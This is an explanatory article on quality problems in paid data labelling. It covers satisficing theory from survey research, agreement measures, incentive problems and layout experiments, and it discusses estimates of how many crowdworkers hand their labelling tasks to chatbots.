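# Satisficing, low effort and language model use among crowdworkers who label data

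## Paid labelling and how its quality is measured

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching human judgements to raw material, such as the species of a bird in a photograph, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. AI developers use the labels to train and test their models. Much of the work goes to crowdworkers, people who do small tasks for pay through an online platform or a contractor. A crowdworker who labels data is called an annotator, and the researcher or company that posts and pays for the task is called the requester.

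Requesters pay for a considered human judgement but do not always get one. Some annotators satisfice, which is survey researchers' term for giving a good enough answer without thinking the question through. Others let a large language model answer for them. Their labels have the same format as carefully considered ones. Wrong labels, whatever their cause, appear even in datasets that many researchers rely on. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites estimated error rates of 6.1% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, and 23.9% for TACRED, a dataset of relationships between named people and organisations.

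### A labelling job from start to finish

The chip company NVIDIA released a large set of preference labels in March 2025. A preference label is a worker's judgement of which of two or more model answers is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected them, and the steps are typical.

The requester first assembles the items. NVIDIA's team took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and generated two answers to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response 1 is two correct sentences about blotting and cold water. Response 2 is longer and friendlier, but one of its eight steps is a hot rinse that can shrink wool.

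Annotators then receive instructions, which at NVIDIA run to several pages. They skip some items, such as those that contain personal data or ask for medical advice. For the rest, they rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 on five scales, including correctness and overall helpfulness, and then compare the two. The comparison has six options, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no middle option, plus a separate one for "Neither response is valid". A choice from a fixed list like this is a bounded response, as opposed to free text. Annotators also write a sentence or two to justify their choice. They may use a search engine but not a language model.

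Three to five annotators judged each item independently, and the team combined their scores into one. It dropped any item that an annotator had called invalid. For each remaining item, it kept the three closest scores, discarded the item if those scores spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3 would therefore become 2, or "Response 2 is better", and the final label would not show that two annotators preferred Response 1. The finished dataset has 40,476 items, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

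To train a chatbot on such labels, developers usually fit a reward model first. This is a program that assigns a score *r* to every answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the reward model gives a 73% probability that an annotator will prefer the first. Fitting the reward model raises the scores of answers that annotators chose and lowers the scores of those they passed over. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. If enough annotators choose Response 2 in the wool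 example, training favours a long answer that contains a mistake.

### Open platforms and contractors

On an open platform, anyone who passes the requester's filters can take the task. The best-known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. At its peak it reportedly had more than 500,000 workers, who typically earned a few cents per task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). The requester set the price, decided how many workers should answer each item, and could approve or reject each submission. If the requester made no decision within 30 days, the submission was approved automatically. A rejected submission earned the worker nothing and lowered their approval rating, which could shut them out of future tasks, according to CloudResearch's *rejecting workers*, a guide for requesters. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according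 to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

Prolific began as a platform for academic studies and now also hosts labelling work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a job there that took about 30 minutes and paid $14 an hour. Participants compared two answers, shown side by side, to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, using a five-point scale that included "about the same". The researchers collected 972 judgements and discarded 151 (16%) for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks (items included only to test whether the worker is reading) or other abnormal behaviour.

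AI companies tend to buy their labels from contractors that supply vetted annotators, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026). Vetting can be fairly thorough. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators from Scale AI took a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses, and at least two people reviewed every annotation afterwards. For the 2025 dataset, the contractors wanted annotators with a relevant degree for science items and software engineering experience for code. The line between vetted annotators and crowdworkers is loose, however, and *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) lists Scale AI and Surge AI alongside Prolific as sources of crowdworkers. A qualification test also establishes only that a person can do the task, not that they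 will still do it properly four hundred items later.

### Majority vote and agreement

Most requesters who collect several labels per item use majority vote, keeping the label that most annotators chose. Among the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues reviewed, only three reported using probabilistic aggregation, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their votes accordingly. Majority vote works well when annotators make mistakes independently. For example, if three annotators each have an 80% chance of giving the right answer, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Voting is much less effective against mistakes with a common cause, for example when all three annotators favour the longer answer or paste the item into the same chatbot.

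The spread of labels before the vote is also the usual evidence of quality. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage misleads, because people who guess also agree some of the time, and they agree most of the time when one label is far more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 comments as harmful or harmless:

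| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each calls 10% of the comments harmful, so by chance both would say "harmful" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both "harmless" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes *p*ₑ 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A third worker who clicks "harmless" a hundred times without reading anything also agrees with Ana on 90 comments, but chance agreement is then 0.90 too, so kappa is zero.

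Kappa has a weighted version for ordered scales, which penalises a disagreement between −3 and +3 much more than one between 1 and 2. NVIDIA's 2025 dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high for a matter of taste, but the team calculated it after removing outlying labels and the items with the widest disagreement. Such filtering raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement. In the previous dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the makers kept only the three closest labels per item and removed annotators whom the contractor deemed "untrusted" or who often disagreed with others. Some of those annotators were presumably careless, but removing careful people with unusual opinions would have raised kappa in much the same way.

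High agreement does not prove that labels are correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They point out that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. Several interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement because reviewers expect it.

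### Low effort, error, unclear instructions and disagreement

An annotator looks at the two answers about the wool jumper and submits "Response 2 is better". This could have happened in at least four ways.

The annotator may have made little effort, glancing at the two answers and picking the longer one. Or the annotator may have read both with care but not known that hot water shrinks wool, an honest error that more careful reading would not have prevented. The instructions may be at fault if annotators are told to choose the "more helpful" answer but not how to weigh one mistake against six useful extra steps. Finally, the annotator may have noticed the hot rinse, decided to ignore it, and still preferred the fuller answer, which is real disagreement with the people who chose Response 1.

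All four causes produce the same label, but their remedies have little in common. Closer supervision may help with low effort, and training with error. Unclear instructions need rewriting, and real disagreement may need no remedy at all. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers, studied by other researchers, who treated every case of low agreement as worker error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale was more likely due to ambiguous instructions or to items that nobody could have labelled from the information given.

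Instructions are hard to get right even for a well-funded requester. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, one response is "slightly better" than another if their helpfulness ratings differ by 0 to 1 points, and "better" if they differ by 1 to 2. Two careful annotators who both see a difference of exactly one point can therefore follow the rule and submit different labels. Task layout can also affect labels. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment in which the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same task.

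Whether disagreement counts as a fault depends partly on what the requester is buying. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. Annotators who sincerely disagreed with the researchers were therefore poorly suited to that job, though a requester who wants to know what the public thinks would need them. What the requester wants also matters when a language model supplied the labels. For Harvey and colleagues, the problem is who made the choice. They hold that if the requester wanted a human preference, a model's choice is the wrong thing even when it matches what most people would have said.

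A single label is weak evidence that an annotator was careless. Liu and colleagues model a careless preference label as a coin flip. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge a pair on which 90% of careful people prefer Response 1, and 100 of the annotators flip coins. About 50 of the coin-flippers will choose Response 2, and so will about 90 of the 900 careful annotators. A requester who removed everyone who chose Response 2 would lose more careful workers than careless ones and miss about half the coin-flippers.

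Asking annotators the same question twice helps separate lasting differences between them from momentary lapses. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and momentary lapses. In one of their examples, annotators check a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. One answers "true" both times and another answers "false" both times, which suggests a lasting difference between them, in this case medical knowledge. In another example, an annotator checks the true claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and answers "true" the first time and "false" the second, which suggests a lapse. With only one label per person, the two cases could not be told apart. Yet requesters seldom ask anyone the same question twice. A survey cited by Harvey and colleagues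 found 56 papers reporting such a test among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

With preference labels, even repeated answers are hard to interpret. In the Prolific study, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in only 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the gap suggests that many of the reversals were close calls. In some cases, participants may have had no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked to choose will do so whether or not they hold a view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6%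 of prompts.

### How to score a quality check

Requesters cannot see effort directly, so they use checks to estimate it. Every check misses some bad work and wrongly flags some good work. Its sensitivity is the share of bad work it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good work it flags.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are careless, and a check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 80 careless workers and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 careful ones, so 36% of the workers it flags are careful. If only 20 of the 1,000 are careless, the same check catches 16 and wrongly flags 49, so about three quarters of the workers it flags are careful. A requester who rejects work because of a check therefore needs to know both rates and roughly how common careless work is, and can't learn any of these from the number of removals alone. The 151 judgements that the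 Prolific researchers discarded could be mostly bad work or include a lot of honest work, and some of the 821 they kept may be careless.

### Why costly checking rewards doing less

An annotator paid a fixed $7 for a half-hour task earns $14 an hour by working carefully, or $42 an hour by clicking through in ten minutes, if nobody notices. The requester bears the consequences of low effort but sees only the labels, a problem economists call moral hazard. Inspecting preference labels is a slow way to detect low effort, because careful people often disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on a typical pair, a careful annotator will match a careful expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on every fifth item will match 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an inspector would have to examine to tell a committed annotator from a slacker. On three of four real preference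 datasets, it took 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level, even with an ideal test that was given the share of people who preferred each answer. Far fewer were needed on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, an expert might have to redo up to half the work, and a company that could afford that could simply hire experts to do the labelling.

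## Satisficing in surveys and in labelling

Money explains why an annotator might do less than the requester wants, but not which parts of the work they will skip or what labels they will submit instead. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because people who fill in questionnaires also get tired or bored and start giving answers that are just good enough. Their best-known explanation is the theory of satisficing, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed in 1991.

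### Simon's idea applied to surveys

The term "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information. He observed that people often take the first option that meets their standard instead of comparing every option to find the best. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer above a certain price.

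Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for the same habit in the 1980 General Social Survey. In interviews, about 470 American adults had rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% did so for all but one or two. Survey researchers use the term "straightlining" for giving the same answer to item after item regardless of content. Ratings varied less among people with less education (a correlation of 0.25), which fits the idea that people satisfice more when a question is harder for them.

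Some of these people may sincerely have thought that all 13 qualities were extremely important. When Krosnick and Alwin removed the people whose ratings varied least, the results looked more like those from surveys that make people rank the qualities. For example, the correlation between valuing conformity and valuing self-direction went from −0.12 to as low as −0.47. This supports their explanation only weakly, because removing people with uniform ratings would make the correlation more negative whatever their reasons for rating that way.

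Simon's house seller bears the consequences of the price they accept, whereas a survey respondent loses nothing by giving a poor answer. For an annotator who cares only about the money, a label is good enough if the requester pays for it.

### Four steps and two kinds of shortcut

The theory starts from four steps in answering a question, which survey researchers had already distinguished in work such as *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). People work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgement, and turn that judgement into one of the available answers.

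A careful annotator comparing the two answers about red wine on a wool jumper first reads the question, both answers and the instructions, and works out what "better" is supposed to mean. Second, they recall or look up how to wash wool. Third, they weigh the hot rinse in Response 2 against that response's extra steps. Fourth, they choose an option between −3 and +3. The second step differs somewhat from its counterpart in a survey because much of what the annotator needs is on the screen. Skimming is therefore a bigger risk in labelling than in a survey about people's own lives.

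Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, distinguishes two ways people reduce this work. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps but do each carelessly. A weak satisficer might skim Response 2, like its friendly tone, vaguely remember that wool needs some care, and pick "slightly better" without considering the other options. In strong satisficing, people skip the search for information and the judgement altogether. They look for a cue that points to an answer they can easily choose and, if necessary, defend. If they find none, they answer arbitrarily. Length is a convenient cue in the wool example, since the annotator can see at a glance which answer is longer, and "more detailed" will probably be accepted as a written reason. Krosnick treats the two kinds as points on a scale, with fully careful answering at one end.

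According to Krosnick, satisficing is more likely when a task is difficult and when the person doing it has low ability or low motivation. Difficulty includes obscure wording and distractions as well as the subject itself. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic. Motivation depends partly on fatigue, interest and whether people believe their answers will be useful. An annotator who has to compare two long answers about tax law, knows little about tax and is in the fourth hour of a shift has all three problems.

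The survey evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Krosnick's review cites many studies in which shortcuts were more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, and several in which they increased with difficult questions or fatigue. Interest in the topic mattered less than the theory implies. Krosnick and Alwin found that parents' ratings of children's qualities varied no more than those of people without children. Other studies Krosnick cites found that people were no more likely to agree by default on issues they considered unimportant. Requesters therefore have reason to doubt that annotators will work carefully just because the material interests them.

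### The signs, and what they would look like in labelling

Survey researchers rarely see satisficing directly, so they look for patterns it should produce. One such pattern is choosing the first acceptable option. People who read a list tend to start at the top and look for reasons to accept each option, so they may stop at an early one that seems reasonable. Krosnick reviewed studies of questions with distinct options, such as which of several problems is most important. Whenever the order of written options made a difference, people chose options more often when they were listed early. When interviewers read the options aloud, people usually favored the later ones, probably because they were fresher in memory.

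Another sign of satisficing is acquiescence, the tendency to agree by default. Across seven studies that Krosnick cites, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while 10% disagreed with both. Some psychologists attribute this to agreeable personalities, and some sociologists to deference towards interviewers of higher status. Krosnick argues that satisficing explains more of the evidence, because acquiescence increases when questions are difficult or people are tired.

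"Don't know" is harder to interpret because it may be an honest answer or a way to avoid thinking. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* describes nine experiments in which such options appealed most to people with the least education, who might have more trouble forming an opinion but might also be more likely to satisfice. Krosnick notes that offering a "no opinion" option does not make the remaining answers more reliable, and that people who choose it often give meaningful opinions when pressed. Purely random answers are the most extreme sign of satisficing and among the hardest to recognise, since a random choice can match a considered one.

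All of these signs have plausible counterparts in the wool task, but researchers have tested only some of them in labelling of any kind:

| Sign in surveys | Counterpart in the wool task | Evidence from labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing Response 1 because it comes first and seems fine | Analogy; experiments with tick-box layouts offer indirect evidence |
| Following an easy cue | Choosing the longer answer | Analogy |
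| Agreeing by default | Accepting a label that the software suggests | An experiment with wrong AI suggestions, though trust may also explain the results |
| Straightlining | Giving every response 3 out of 5 | Little research |
| "Don't know" | Choosing "Neither response is valid" to avoid a comparison | An experiment with a "don't know" button, which few annotators used |
| Random choice | Clicking any option | Analogy |
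| Skipping the search for information | Not checking whether hot water shrinks wool | Analogy |

Two of these shortcuts lead to opposite labels in the wool example. An annotator who takes the first acceptable answer chooses Response 1, which happens to be correct, while one who judges by length chooses Response 2. Low effort therefore doesn't bias labels in any one direction, and some careless labels will be right.

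Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, make the general case for applying survey research to training data. They point out that a labelling screen often looks just like a web survey, and that both depend on people giving their real judgement. But much of their paper consists of hypotheses for others to test, and some survey findings do not seem to carry over to labelling. They cite an experiment in which half the annotators had a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. They take this as preliminary evidence that the button does not encourage satisficing. It is weak evidence of how much satisficing there was, though, because an annotator who doesn't want to think can click any label just as quickly as "don't know", and an ordinary label is less likely to attract the requester's attention.

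Straightlining and speeding (answering faster than one could have read the material) are familiar signs of satisficing, but Beck's (2025) dissertation on labelling, *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes both as under-explored in annotation research.

### Splitting and reordering a hate-speech task

The most detailed evidence on task layout comes from hate-speech labelling. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran the experiment in which the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59%. They took 3,000 tweets and recruited 917 American annotators on Prolific, each of whom labelled up to 50 tweets. The annotators had to decide whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language, and a tweet could contain both. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts and collected three sets of labels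 per tweet in each:

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

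The single screen produced the lowest share of both labels. Satisficing could explain this, because an annotator who has ticked "offensive language" may feel finished with the tweet and not consider whether it is also hate speech. Separate screens make them answer both questions. Eye-tracking studies cited by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter found similar behaviour in surveys, where people do not read every option in a list before ticking some.

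Low effort could also have raised the figures for the other four layouts. A separate yes-or-no question can lead people to agree by default, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge, so some of the additional labels may be careless. Kern and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, and did not treat the tweets' original labels as correct. The experiment therefore shows that layout changes labels, but not which layout gets the most careful ones.

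Careful annotators who are trying to follow the instructions could produce the same differences. Someone who sees "hate speech" and "offensive language" side by side may take them as alternatives, the first for severe cases and the second for milder ones, even after reading that both can apply. If the labels appear on separate screens, the same person may well apply both to a severe case. Krosnick describes a good deal of research showing that people infer what a question means from how the researcher presents it, much as they do in conversation.

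The order of labelling also had an effect. Annotators who labelled all their tweets for hate speech first found less offensive language afterwards (54.4%) than those who started with offensive language (59.0%). Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible reason. Another is contrast, since a merely rude tweet may seem mild to someone who has just judged the same tweets for hatred. Beck reports that annotators in a follow-up study became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. Fatigue, contrast and growing familiarity with the material are all consistent with this result.

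An earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), makes the satisficing explanation harder to accept. It also compared one screen with two. According to figures that Kern and colleagues quote, annotators found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both labels were on one screen. With two screens, the figure was 35.4% if the hate-speech question came first and 33.8% if it came second. Splitting the task reduced the share of offensive-language labels in the earlier experiment but increased it in the later one. If carelessness on the single screen were the main cause, the share should have moved in the same direction both times, unless some other difference between the experiments reversed the effect.

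Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels did worst, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tweets with and without the label) of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the others. For hate speech, the results were mixed, and by one common measure the single-screen classifier did slightly better than the rest. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call the experiment a clear example of survey findings carrying over to labelling. That is fair about the effect of layout, but the case that satisficing caused it is much weaker.

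### When one answer means more work

Survey respondents sometimes learn which answers save them time. Suppose an interviewer asks whether you have bought a coat recently, and a "yes" leads to questions about the price, the shop and how you paid. The interviewer then does the same for shoes and other items. When asked about furniture, you may say "no" even if you have just bought a sofa. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting. They study it by comparing this format with one that asks all the opening questions first, so that people answer them before learning that a "yes" leads to more questions. People say "yes" more often in the second format.

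Motivated misreporting is related to satisficing but more deliberate. A satisficer gives a plausible answer without working out whether it is true, while a misreporter may know that the answer is false.

Labelling tasks often contain similar incentives. A form that asks for a reason after every choice, as NVIDIA's did, does not favour either response in this way. But if a form asked for a source only when the annotator reported a factual error, overlooking the hot rinse would be quicker. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of incentive on 2,784 annotators recruited through Prolific. Each annotator saw ten tables from company reports, each below a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Annotators had to mark each figure as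 correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and offered half the annotators a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 fee, for being among the most accurate 10%. They then scored everyone on the remaining seven figures, four of which were wrong.

Annotators who had to supply the correct value marked fewer figures as incorrect, as the researchers had predicted, and missed more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but these annotators also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the group that only had to click, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. For example, an annotator who rejects three of four wrong figures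 and one of three correct ones judges five of the seven correctly, as does an annotator who rejects two wrong figures and no correct ones.

The extra work changed people's behaviour, but low effort is only one possible reason. Some annotators may have let a suspicious figure stand to avoid typing. Others may have put in more effort by going back to the table for the right value, then accepted the AI's figure because they found it was correct. Even if accuracy stays the same, a requester may care which mistakes remain. A missed error leaves the AI's mistake in the dataset, and several annotators who check the same suggestion may all miss it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create more work for the person who rejects it.

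Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference to accuracy. The bonus was small, worth about 7.5 pence per person on average, so this result does not rule out an effect of better incentives. The kind of error mattered much more. Annotators caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules in the instructions. Beck and colleagues think that most people were already trying and that the harder items were too difficult for them.

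They also infer that few people were straightlining or speeding, because accuracy differed so much between tables. This does not quite follow, because someone who accepted every figure would be right on the correct ones and wrong on the others, so their accuracy would differ too. The 82% is better evidence, because anyone who accepted everything would have missed the typing mistakes, so at most 18% of annotators can have done so.

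Annotators who viewed AI more favourably also accepted more wrong suggestions. Agreeing with a suggested label may therefore reflect misplaced trust, much as agreeing with an interviewer may reflect deference. A requester cannot tell from the label alone whether the annotator was lazy or trusting.

### Where labelling differs from a survey

Survey respondents usually answer many different questions and finish when the survey ends, whereas annotators may judge hundreds of similar items and often decide when to stop. Repetition can cause boredom and fatigue, which Krosnick would expect to increase satisficing, but it also gives annotators practice and makes the instructions easier to apply. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter consider both outcomes possible. A drop in time per item could therefore mean that an annotator is getting better at the job or has stopped paying attention.

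Repetition also makes straightlining harder to interpret. A respondent who gives the same answer to twenty varied questions is probably not reading them. But if 90% of the comments in a dataset are harmless and appear in random order, a careful annotator has about a 12% chance of correctly labelling any given run of twenty as all harmless (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). Over several hundred comments, the annotator is almost certain to produce at least one such run.

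Pay is another difference between surveys and labelling. Krosnick lists self-expression, intellectual challenge and a wish to help governments make better decisions among the reasons people answer surveys carefully. Beck describes a study of a forum for Mechanical Turk workers in which money was by far the most important motive, although some accepted slightly lower pay for work they enjoyed. In another study, workers did more when they thought the task was meaningful. Money may motivate people to finish more items but not to think harder about each one. Studies of performance-related pay have had mixed results, according to Beck and colleagues, and higher fixed pay does not consistently improve labels.

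Requesters can also reject work or remove people from a project, which survey interviewers generally cannot do. This could make annotators more careful. Krosnick notes that people agree by default less often in face-to-face interviews than on the telephone, perhaps because they feel more accountable. But an annotator who fears rejection may instead try to look careful, for example by avoiding extreme ratings or choosing the label most others are likely to choose. That would be a form of strong satisficing in which the requester's checks serve as the cue. This extension of the theory is plausible, but the experiments on layout and AI suggestions did not test it.

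The four steps and the three causes still help requesters work out where a labelling task might go wrong. The signs of satisficing are less reliable in labelling than in surveys, because repetition, pay and layout can produce similar patterns among annotators who are doing their best.

### Is using a chatbot a form of satisficing?

An annotator who pastes the two wool answers into a chatbot and submits its verdict is, in one respect, strongly satisficing, because they skip both the search for information and the judgement and go straight to an answer that looks reasonable. The same three causes may also apply. A difficult item, a poor grasp of the subject or a long shift could each make a chatbot more tempting.

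The resulting label still depends on the text of both answers, and the chatbot may well mention the hot rinse that a hurried annotator would miss. A strong satisficer goes by a superficial cue or by chance, so their labels have little to do with whether the advice is sound. A chatbot's verdicts change from item to item and come with fluent explanations, and there is no particular reason to expect straightlining, default agreement or random choices from someone who consults a chatbot about every item. An annotator's own ability also matters less. Under Krosnick's theory, people who find a question hard tend to give worse answers, but an annotator who knows nothing about wool can submit a chatbot's correct verdict.

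How much of the work the annotator hands over also matters. One annotator might ask a chatbot only whether hot water shrinks wool, which replaces the search for information but not the judgement. Another might make the judgement alone and use the chatbot to improve the grammar of the written reason. Both may be trying to do a better job, even if they are breaking the requester's rules. At the other extreme, an AI agent (a model that operates the browser) completes the task, and no person goes through any of the four steps, even carelessly.

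For these reasons, chatbot use is better treated as a separate behaviour that sometimes has the same causes as satisficing. The distinction matters most for preference labels, because a chatbot's answer may be well argued and still not be the human opinion the requester wanted.

The two behaviours can also occur together. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better is in much the same position as the participants who checked emissions figures. Both have been given a suggestion, and to reject it they would have to work out the answer themselves. The annotator may check the suggestion properly or accept it after a glance, and if it is right, the label will be the same either way.

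## How often crowdworkers use language models

Estimates of how many crowdworkers use chatbots range from zero to more than 80%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), over 80% of survey participants on Mechanical Turk appeared to have used one, compared with under 10% on Prolific and none in a Prolific group that the researchers had asked not to use chatbots. The choice of platform explains part of this variation, and most of the rest comes from what researchers count and how they measure it.

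Suppose 100 workers each complete 100 tasks, one of which is to summarise a long article. Sixty use a chatbot for the summary and nothing else. A researcher who studies only the summaries will find that 60% are LLM-assisted, meaning a large language model supplied all or part of the response. A researcher who asks the workers whether they have ever used a chatbot on the platform will also get 60%, if everyone answers truthfully. But a researcher who examines all 10,000 submissions will find that only 0.6% are LLM-assisted.

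Researchers also define use differently. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) separates partial use, such as help with translation or wording, from full delegation to an AI agent. Xu and Malkin count anyone who had a model's help with at least one written answer, even if it only corrected the grammar, because a requester cannot tell an edited answer from an invented one. Other researchers don't count such editing.

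### A summarising task on Mechanical Turk

The best-known estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They paid $1 per summary of about 100 words and expected each one to take four minutes. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries.

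Ready-made detectors did badly on this kind of text. One, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier. Their examples of human writing were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They also had ChatGPT write 320 summaries of the same abstracts, using the workers' instructions as the prompt. The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training and 97% of the time on abstracts that were new to it.

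The classifier gives each summary a probability that ChatGPT produced it, so the estimate depends on the cut-off the researchers choose. With a cut-off of 50%, they counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as LLM-assisted. With a cut-off of 98%, they counted 15 (33%). The widely quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs and is not a margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals are wider, at 31% to 61% for the 50% cut-off and 20% to 45% for the 98% cut-off.

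Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had only copied phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use. (Xu and Malkin cite another study in which up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text, and they treat that figure as an upper bound on chatbot use.) Better evidence came from 13 summaries that workers had pasted but that shared little text with the abstract. The classifier flagged 10 of them, even with the stricter cut-off, which suggests that the pasted text came from a chatbot.

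The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. This is weak evidence that it rarely flags human writing, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of all human summaries would still flag none of five about 13% of the time ((2/3)⁵ = 0.13).

The study is good evidence that many workers on one platform used ChatGPT for one tempting task. It is much weaker evidence about crowdwork in general, and Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge this limit for tasks that suit a chatbot less well. A later version of the experiment, run on Prolific, found that about 30% of workers used language models, according to Prolific's *LLM use in research*, which stresses that the task was designed to make AI attractive and was not typical of the platform. This point is fair, though Prolific has a commercial interest in making it.

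### What workers report about themselves

Asking workers directly avoids inferring chatbot use from their writing, but depends on their honesty and memory. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants reported using language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), the researchers surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting to chatbot use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they sometimes used a chatbot for help with writing, and less than 10% said they did so very frequently. The share of answers involving a chatbot was therefore probably much smaller than the share of workers who had ever used one.

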